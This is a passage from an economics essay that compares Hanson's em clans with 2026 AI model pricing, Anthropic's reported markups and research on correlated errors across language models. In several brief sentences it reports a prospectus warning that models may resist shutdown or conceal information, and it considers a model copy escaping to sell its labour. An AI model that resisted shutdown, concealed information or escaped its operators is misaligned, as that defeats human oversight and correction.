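When a reader asked why the top clan's leisure mattered, Hanson answered that almost all ems are the very best at what they do, so the top clan's leisure is the typical em's leisure. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison between clans and brands. If the leading clan in each occupation did 61% of the work, the other 39% would go to clans with a smaller lead or none.

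Hanson considered 20 minutes of leisure a day an underestimate, partly because the gap in ability is probably larger than his calculation assumed. The top clans might also cooperate. If the best two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes a day and the second 10, instead of 20 and none. Hanson also observed that each of the world's five richest people has recently been about 10% richer than the next. If em incomes were spaced similarly, the best worker could take an extra hour of leisure a day. This comparison is weak because great fortunes come largely from owning companies and build up over decades. His final estimate was two to six minutes of leisure per hour of work.

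Another reader objected that the best worker's advantage over the median grows enormously as jobs get harder, and becomes infinite when half the population can't do the job at all. This is true, but the wage premium depends on the best worker's lead over the runner-up. The second-best surgeon in the world may be only 3% behind the best, even though most people can't perform surgery.

A 3% premium is small for each worker but can add up to a very large sum for a clan. At 3.3 cents an hour, the bookkeeper's clan would recover its $10 million after about 300 million hours, which is a year's work for 150,000 copies. An average clan in Hanson's forecast would have more than three billion members, and at the same rates the premium would bring it about $200 billion a year.

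If wages covered only hardware, the runner-up em could not pay for its own scan and training, so Hanson also expected a premium large enough to bring a second em into each line of work. That premium probably affects em wages more than the 3% lead does.

### Contracts and copies that would break them

Hanson expected clans to use contracts to keep wages above running cost. In a reply at Overcoming Bias, he explained that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing and in return takes a fraction of their wages. When a new job opens, a member may make a copy to fill it only if the copy will pay that fraction too. The copy therefore can't accept a wage that just covers her hardware.

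The commenter who had described the auction asked why a copy would respect such a contract if the alternative was deletion. A copy who can't find work at the clan's wage has nothing to lose by working for less. One defector would be enough to undercut that wage, because an employer could make as many copies of her as it needed. A clan might try to prevent this by owning its members outright, but it would then have to stop any of them from escaping. The commenter doubted that data security could ever be good enough to hold a clever mind that was trying to get out.

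Hanson's reply, that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt, doesn't explain how a court could enforce the contracts against a defector who faced deletion anyway. But a court could also act against her employer and the owner of the hardware she runs on, who both have plenty to lose. If the clan can sue her employer for the share it is owed, the employer gains little by hiring her cheaply. Software companies already collect license fees from businesses that could easily copy the software. Enforcement would be much harder if an employer could run the copies in secret, or in a country whose courts ignored the contract.

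It is unclear how far above running cost these contracts would hold wages. The commenter said that chapter 12 of *The Age of Em* puts wages at about twice the cost of hardware, and argued that the two should be equal. Hanson defended the contracts in his replies but did not address the figure. The bookkeeper would have to earn $2 an hour if 5,000 copies shared the $10 million cost of training her for a year, but only $1.10 if 50,000 did. The multiple therefore depends on how many copies share the cost of each piece of training, and two is only a rough guide.

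### Anthropic's markup

The best evidence on what an AI developer earns per copy comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. The company reports its "compute efficiency", or revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents per dollar of this spending, according to Tully. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08.

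The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. Sacra cautions that it is not a gross margin, because the spending covers more than answering customers' requests. A gross margin is the part of the price left after the direct cost of providing the service:

gross margin = (price − direct cost) ÷ price.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin of 85%, much higher than the compute ratio would suggest. At that margin, direct cost is 15% of the price, so the price is about 6.7 times direct cost.

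The 85% margin probably counts only the cost of serving customers and excludes research and training. By Downing's figures, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so its margin over that cost was above 81%. Anthropic's total compute spending took up 48% of revenue in the second quarter, which leaves a margin of at most 52%.

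| Case | Cost counted | Price per $1 of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best em clan, charging only for its lead | Hardware to run the em | $1.03 |
| Em wages at the commenter's figure | Hardware to run the em | $2.00 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute, including research | $1.72 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | All compute, including research | $2.08 |
| Anthropic at an 85% margin | Probably only serving customers | $6.67 |

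The em figure of 2 counts only the hardware that runs the worker. Its closest match is Anthropic's 6.7, not 2.08, because 6.7 also compares price with running cost. On that basis, Anthropic's markup is more than three times as large as the one the commenter attributed to Hanson.

Very little of this markup was rent. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, or about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, it lost $1.3 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion.

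Anthropic couldn't stop its research and keep its customers for long. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong 2026) reports that models more than six months old bring in less than 20% of its revenue, and compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio depends on its next film. If Anthropic has to keep training new models to stay in the market, most of what it spends on them is a cost of staying there rather than rent it chooses to spend on research.

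The short life of each model also helps explain why the markup has to be so large. With ten thousand copies, the bookkeeper's owner needs to charge 50 cents an hour above running cost to recover $10 million in a year. The owner needs $1 if a better bookkeeper will replace her after six months, but only 5 cents if she stays employable for ten years. An em clan whose skills lasted that long could recover a large fixed cost from a small markup.

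### Why a small lead can be worth so much

Anthropic's need for a high price doesn't explain why customers pay it. Under Hanson's rule, the best supplier can charge for its lead over the runner-up, and no developer is 6.7 times as good as its nearest rival. But he was calculating for an economy in which hardware is the main cost of labor. Today people usually supervise the models they use, and an hour of their time costs far more than an hour of the model's.

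Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour works with a model that costs $1 an hour to run. A rival sells its model at cost, so the engineer and the model together cost $76. If a better model makes the pair 3.3% more productive, the employer should be willing to pay 3.3% of $76, or about $2.50, on top of the $1. The better model's owner can charge about $3.50, while an em clan with the same lead could charge $1.03. The owner needs a lead of only about 7.5% to charge 6.7 times the model's running cost.

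This premium should shrink as models need less supervision. If the model did the whole job alone, a 3.3% lead would again be worth about 3 cents per dollar of computing. Hanson's low estimate may therefore become a better guide to AI prices as AI replaces more of the people who now work with it.

A standard rule about pricing also suggests that customers aren't very sensitive to price. For a seller that sets its price to earn as much profit as possible,

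margin = 1 ÷ elasticity,

where elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A margin of 85% implies an elasticity of about 1.2, while the em figure of twice hardware cost implies 2.

Some evidence suggests a higher elasticity at Anthropic. Armstrong notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of its Opus model in November 2025. He sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. But the cheaper model was also new and better, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from the lower price.

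Anthropic might also keep prices high because it lacks the hardware to serve the customers that lower prices would attract. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic needed $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which the company said cost "significantly more" than what it buys on long contracts. At those prices, an extra hour of Claude's work costs Anthropic more than an average hour, so its markup on extra sales was probably well below 6.7.

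### Why the average token became cheaper

The subsistence argument predicts that competition will push prices down towards running costs. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% during 2026, but only a fall in sellers' markups would be evidence that competition is eroding rents. The average can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models or buy cheaper kinds of token, or because running costs fall.

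Customers did switch to open-weight models, which now cost about a tenth as much per token as closed-weight ones. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 78% in the year to November 2026. Even if open-weight tokens had been free throughout, this shift would have cut the average price by only 68%.

The rest of the fall must have come from changes within each group. If the average price started at 100, an 84% fall took it to 16. In November, closed-weight models had 22% of tokens and about 74% of spending, which puts their average price at 16 × 0.74 ÷ 0.22, or 54. A year earlier, they had 69% of tokens, so their average price must have been between 100, if open-weight models cost the same, and 145, if open-weight models were free. If the 84% fall covers the same period as these shares, the average price of a closed-weight token fell by between 46% and 63%.

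Agents could account for most or all of that even if no seller changed its prices. OpenRouter's prices for cached input, new input and output are in the ratio 1 to 8 to 28. If a person's request is three quarters new input and one quarter output, its average token costs as much as 13 cached ones. If an agent's request is 80% cached input, 19% new input and 1% output, its average token costs as much as 2.6 cached ones. With these invented proportions, the rise in agents' share of tokens from 19% to 79% would by itself cut the average price by 57%.

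For customers, the price of a finished task is a better measure than the price of a token. According to Armstrong, Anthropic said that each of its releases cuts the cost per task by 25 to 45%, so two such releases would cut it by 44 to 70%. Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). A new model can lower the cost per task by having a lower price per token or by using fewer tokens.

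Anthropic also estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. That is only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, which still rose by 47% because customers bought much more of Claude's work.

None of this shows whether markups fell, because lower prices may have followed lower costs. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's filing doesn't give the number of tokens its models processed, or its revenue and costs per token. They want regulators to require such figures, much as American oil and gas producers must already report their output, average price received and average production cost. With those figures for each model, one could separate changes in cost from changes in markup.

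Until then, compute efficiency is the best available clue. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even though the price of a task was falling. Its costs probably fell faster than its prices, so its markup on serving customers probably rose. But the ratio could also have risen because a smaller share of compute went to research. It will also become harder to interpret as Anthropic starts to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, because accounting rules spread the cost of such leases over time.

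One would expect open-weight models to be priced close to their running cost, since several hosts can sell the same model. If hosts charged exactly that cost, and all closed-weight models had an 85% margin, markups would explain a factor of 6.7 in the tenfold price gap. The remaining factor of 1.5 could come from closed-weight models costing more to run, or from a different mix of tokens. These assumptions are too simple to be exactly right, but they suggest that most of the gap could be markup.

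### Who keeps the difference

In Hanson's forecast, the best clan collects the premium, but its working members might not benefit from it. A commenter at Overcoming Bias pointed out that whoever controls a clan decides how to spend the share of wages it takes from its ems. Hanson agreed that his figure of 20 minutes of leisure was only what a clan could afford. He thought members would control their clans unusually well because they are so similar.

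The commenter doubted this and gave the example of a clan that needs to learn a new technology. The cheapest way might be to train one member, switch off all the others and copy the trained one. Members with equal votes would presumably refuse, so a clan that gave most of them no say could have lower costs. Competition might therefore favor clans whose workers have little control over the money they earn.

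A language model receives no share of its earnings. A copy of Claude can't undercut Anthropic because it doesn't set its price, own its weights or pay for its hardware. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may resist being shut down or conceal information. But a copy that escaped and offered to work for less would still need chips and a willing customer. A closed-weight lineage thus has price discipline without the contracts that Hanson's clans would need.

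Publishing a model's weights removes most of that discipline. Any host can then run copies and slightly undercut other hosts' prices, much as the commenter expected ems to do. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 works a little like a clan contract, since large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell the model's work. It also applies to the businesses that run the copies, which are easier to sue than the copies.

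Rivals can also compete with a closed-weight model by distilling it. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5 to 7% of its revenue, which comes to $1.7 to $2.3 billion on nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion. Armstrong reports that most of these customers were AI labs distilling Claude. Anthropic cut these customers off in August and September, presumably because it expected their competition to cost it more than they were paying.

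Hardware suppliers collect some of the rent when chips are scarce, as in the auction. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. If its short-term compute cost about 50% more than the same compute on long contracts, the extra expense was about $1.7 billion, enough to explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.72.

Cloud companies may take a further share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their marketplaces, which bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. These companies also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they can earn money from both what it spends and what it sells.

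Customers probably gain a lot too, but the amount is hard to measure. The heaviest 5% of Claude's business users spend about $1,500 a month each, according to Armstrong. At $50 to $100 an hour, that would buy 15 to 30 hours of an engineer's time. If Claude saves a user more time than that, the employer keeps the difference.

Large customers can also bargain for lower prices, and Anthropic's five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Smaller customers can at least switch providers. When Anthropic began selling its own legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to Sacra. By selling finished products, Anthropic can try to capture profits that its customers used to make, but it may lose some of those customers.

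Investors are paying for rents that Anthropic has hardly begun to earn. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 trillion after its operations had lost money over nine months. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that it will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars just to recover its compute commitments. Shareholders may not receive all of any profit beyond that, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the company's stated public purpose.

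## How far copies and rival models make the same mistakes

Copying a good worker is cheap, but the copy adds little to a decision if it makes the same mistakes as the original. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that a large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work. Researchers can now measure this problem in language models, and have found that models from competing companies also share many of their mistakes.

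### What ten opinions are worth

Take two software bookkeepers that each get 10% of invoices wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of invoices. If they always fail together, both will be wrong on 10%. Their error correlation, ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second:

ρ = (share both get wrong − 1%) ÷ (10% − 1%).

If the correlation between the two bookkeepers' errors is 0.3, they both get the same 3.7% of invoices wrong. If it is 0.68, that share rises to 7.1%, and the second bookkeeper is right on fewer than a third of the invoices that the first one gets wrong.

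The same idea gives the value of a larger group. Suppose *N* agents estimate a quantity and a manager averages their answers. Each agent's error has variance σ² (its average squared size, if errors average zero), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum has *N* terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N.

If *M* agents had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ M. The two are equal when

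M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*M* is the number of independent judgments that the *N* agents are worth.

| Error correlation | Ten agents are worth | Any number of agents are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The limit is 1 ÷ ρ, so at high correlations almost all the benefit comes from the first few agents. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes and markets. It also doesn't account for quality, and one very good model may be more useful than three independent poor ones.

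### Copies of one model in a prediction market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, bet against each other in a prediction market. Traders in such a market buy shares in possible answers, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Each copy started with $100, traded in three rounds per question, and kept its winnings for later questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer.

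The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2%. The market's margin of error was about five percentage points, so it may not have been worse, but the nine extra copies brought no visible gain. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%.

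Copies of a model can give different answers because software usually picks each token partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why averaging these answers reduces error so little. In its tests of rough numerical estimation, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation fell to almost zero once the researchers subtracted the model's average answer to each question in that run. Adding copies therefore averages out the random part of the error but cannot remove the model's habitual error on that question.

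Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make the group more varied. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Using different models worked slightly better. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size, the average correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. Ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.40, compared with 1.4 at 0.68.

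Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between copies to preference optimization, a late stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters prefer. They compared versions of the same model saved before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A later stage, which trained the smaller model on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference. They argue that preference optimization concentrates a model's answers on the most likely one, so its copies vary less.

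This seems a good explanation of why copies of one model are alike, but it doesn't explain why rival models are. The training also had a benefit, since the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% at the same stage. The models were small by 2026 standards, and questions about popular misconceptions may produce unusually similar errors.

### How often rival models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from two public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and by Stanford's Helm project, to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

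| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

For a third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

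Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more. Many of the Helm models come from companies that do not disclose model size or architecture. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, even after allowing for company.

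Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. This is hard to explain, because Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One may have been built on the other. If so, this would be another case, like Cursor's Composer 2, in which a company did not at first disclose what its model was built on.

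Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families, each made by a different company. On a mixture of mostly easy tests, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, they averaged 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.59 between different models, with those from the same family not detectably more alike than others.

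These small differences fit poorly with the rule that questions about behavior call for counting lineages, though the comparison isn't exact because a company's family may contain several lineages. Released models seem to make many of the same ordinary mistakes whether or not they are related. Counting lineages is probably more useful for particular faults that descendants inherit than for predicting which models will get a hard question wrong.

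Chen also found that average correlations understate how often every model fails at once. He gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%. Nobody could have solved those 17 problems by voting among the models or by picking the best one for each problem. The 5.2% is uncertain because 17 is a small number and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of those problems.

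*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on how far their responses deviated from what 62 tasks required. Most of the models had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. If this held more widely, the best models would be the least alike, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found. The low correlation comes from one pair of models on a small set of tasks, so for now the leaderboard results seem to be better evidence.

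### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models on forecasting, which is less artificial than exam questions whose answers somebody already knows. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events and later learn what happened. The average error correlation between models was 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

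Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the outcomes. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely, the correlation was still 0.78.

Spiro compared this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. He defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 40% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if all they shared was not knowing the answers. It would have been better to measure individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions in the same way.

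Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after January 2023. The crowd tended to move towards what the models later predicted, but it also moved towards the correct answer. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' predictions had no statistically significant effect.

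This is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. It also covers only the first few months of ChatGPT and a group of forecasters who were much more accurate than the models. People who now regularly ask an AI for answers could be affected far more.

The models may instead have learned human biases from human writing, which is Spiro's interpretation. Before ChatGPT, the crowd was already too optimistic or pessimistic about roughly the same topics as the models were later, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Five categories are too few for much confidence in either number, but the interpretation is plausible.

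### Why competitors' models are alike

If the models learned their biases from human writing, competing models would share mistakes because they train on much of the same text. A possible example comes from *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026), which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Nearly half of these errors concerned whether people used a script for religion. The models usually erred by saying a script had a feature it lacked.

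Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same data might all fail on the same case. The first is bad luck in the random choices made during training, which another training run might avoid. The second is that the data contain nothing that would reveal the right answer. If the data include no example of a certain kind of qualified job applicant, every model may reject such applicants, and training more models on the same data won't help. The paper proves that in the worst case only more data can reduce this second kind of shared failure. A new lineage trained on the same public text would therefore protect against the first kind but not the second.

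Later training may also make rival models' answers more alike. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh compared successive versions of some openly documented models and found that the largest shift towards these common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Begin and colleagues attribute the main effect to a later stage, preference optimization, but they measured whether copies of one model fail on the same questions, whereas Parikh measured how closely a model's choices match those of other models.

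### When sharing a better adviser makes everyone worse off

In the examples so far, shared mistakes make extra opinions less useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared adviser can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate than the advisers it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong.

Suppose two firms are each hiring one of three candidates, whose work is worth 2, 1 and 0. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Two recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

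| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have had if both had kept their recruiters. When the first firm's recruiter undervalues the best candidate, the second firm's recruiter may still notice her, but if the shared algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% with recruiters.

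These numbers come from the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each wrongly ordered pair of candidates divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor here is 2 for recruiters and about 2.17 for the algorithm.

The general theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second then benefits from using a fresh ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though they would do better in total if both used recruiters.

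The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm. In the example, the loss occurs only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If it is lower, the two firms won't both choose the algorithm, and if it is higher, sharing the algorithm is better than using recruiters. The theorem's two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but Kleinberg and Raghavan describe other ranking models where one of them fails or where sharing makes no difference. The losses in their own numerical examples are small, such as 0.551 instead of 0.552 with three firms, and about 4% in another case.

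Later work is also fairly reassuring. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that under broad conditions, firms choosing selfishly among advisers get at least half of the best total value they could have had, so the loss is at most half but could still be large. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm must shut more people out of work, pointing out that the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that several independent algorithms together contain more information than any one of them. A single provider could in principle recover it by combining many algorithms into one, but they doubt this is practical.

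Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas by having language models rank real résumés in a simulated job market. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used the latest model from a different company. The latest models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but in this simulation their greater accuracy mattered more.

### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions

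The two bookkeepers in the earlier example, who each get 10% of invoices wrong, could make correlated errors even with no training, data or ancestor in common. If four fifths of the invoices are so easy that neither ever makes a mistake, and each has an independent 50% chance of error on the rest, both will be wrong on 5% of all invoices. That gives an error correlation of 0.44, which is higher than the 0.40 between different models in the prediction-market experiment.

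*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects to the baselines used in much of the earlier research, some of it by two of the same researchers. A claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumed that a model that is wrong picks at random among the wrong answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed similar leaderboard data with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement among the Helm models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

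A more flexible baseline can always explain more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden differences between questions would make the models look independent. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Its baseline for each question is how often the other models in the sample agree on a wrong answer.

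The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the statistical method classified any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. If all the available models shared a weakness, this method would attribute the resulting errors to the difficulty of the questions.

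Jo and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether the Helm models were really independent or merely too similar for the method to detect it. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models fell into two groups that matched neither their overall accuracy nor the types of question they were good at, but seemed to match their origins, such as their developer and model family. Some similarity due to common origins therefore remains even after taking the objection into account.

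On the same questions, copies of one model make more similar mistakes than different models do. In the prediction-market experiment, correlations averaged 0.68 for the same model and 0.40 for different ones. In the tests of numerical estimation, they were 0.91 and 0.59. General difficulty can't fully explain this gap, because it would make two copies no more alike than two equally accurate rivals.

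The objection also matters less to someone deciding whether to pay for another opinion. If every model fails on the hard invoices, asking ten of them won't help, whatever the reason they fail. The formula for independent judgments should therefore use the full correlation, including the part that comes from difficulty. But models and people must answer the same questions if they are to be compared.

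### Whether rival models are more alike than separate people

The best comparison of this kind is *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026). It used 120 web documents in which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and had 18 models rank the sentences in each document by importance. When 14 sentences were selected from a typical document of 70, two readers had about four in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly nine.

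Much of this overlap arises because people and models both favor sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore subtracted the overlap that position and length would produce. The table shows the remaining overlap as a fraction of the sentences selected.

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different readers | 0.040 |
| Two of the smallest models | 0.041 |
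| Two models, median of all pairs | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Two samples of one reader's highlights | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice | 0.272 |

By this measure, the median pair of models agrees a little more than twice as much as two readers do, and the two leading models agree about five times as much. The similarity rises from 0.056 for two models released in 2024 to 0.178 for two released in 2026.

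One weakness is that the models all followed the same instruction, while the readers had none. A reader looking for a recipe and one looking for a quotation will highlight different things. Employees usually have instructions, so two people given the same task might agree more than these readers did. A second weakness is that the researchers used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's highlights. When they treated both the same way, the gap fell by about half.

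Other studies reach the same conclusion with different tasks. Parikh found that models' one-word answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and a wide range of models standard creativity tests, and found that the models' responses were much more similar to each other than the people's were. None of these tests has a single correct answer, so they don't show how often models and people make the same mistakes. Spiro's study is the main direct comparison of errors, and its evidence is weaker. Still, separately trained models are probably more alike than separate people, at least among the leading models of 2026.

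### What this means for clans

Copies of one person would also make the same mistakes. If a lawyer who misunderstands a tax rule were copied millions of times, the copies would misunderstand it too. Concentration would therefore reduce the variety of judgment in Hanson's economy as well, and the comparison depends on how many model lineages or clans there are and how much they differ.

The formula can include both. Suppose the error correlation is *w* for two copies from the same lineage and *b* for two from different lineages. If we pick two copies at random from a very large population, the chance that they have the same lineage is the sum of the squared shares, which is one divided by the effective number, *E*. Their average correlation is then b + (w − b) ÷ E, and the whole population is worth

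1 ÷ (b + (w − b) ÷ E)

independent judgments. For models, the prediction-market experiment suggests 0.68 for *w* and 0.40 for *b*. For clans, *b* might be 0.2, the middle of Spiro's range for people. Nobody can measure *w* for a clan, so the table uses 0.68 again.

| Effective number | Where it comes from | AI lineages | Clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single lineage or clan | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | Companies' API spending, 2026 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
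| 6.1 | Developers' requests on OpenRouter, October 2026 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 300 clans following Zipf's law | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 300 equal clans | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The correlations come from different tasks, and the second and third rows count companies instead of lineages, so the exact figures don't mean much. But if rival models are this much more alike than people, two or three clans would supply about as much independent judgment as hundreds of AI lineages. More lineages of the present kind would add very little after the first few.

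Clan members would probably drift apart over long careers, which would lower *w*, but with an effective number of 24 clans, reducing *w* from 0.68 to 0.5 raises the result only from 4.5 to 4.7. Similarity between clans matters much more. Employers would choose the leading clans for similar qualities and train them for the same jobs, so these clans might be more alike than randomly chosen people. If that raised *b* to 0.3, the 300 unequal clans would be worth 3.2 judgments instead of 4.5.

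An employer who needs a different opinion can look among billions of people with different upbringings and experiences. Developing a model that makes different mistakes requires different training data, but much of the text that AI developers use is public text that their rivals also use.

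## Failures that a whole lineage shares

If one copy of a model gets a tax question wrong, one customer has a wrong answer, but some failures affect the work of every copy at once. The service that runs the copies can go down. The supplier or a government can withdraw the model. The weights can contain a weakness that every copy shares. Training can also give a model a disposition, such as a preference or a habit of lying, that its descendants inherit. Outages and withdrawals tend to hit one company's models, whatever base they descend from, while weaknesses and dispositions can pass from one company to another with the weights.

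### When the service goes down

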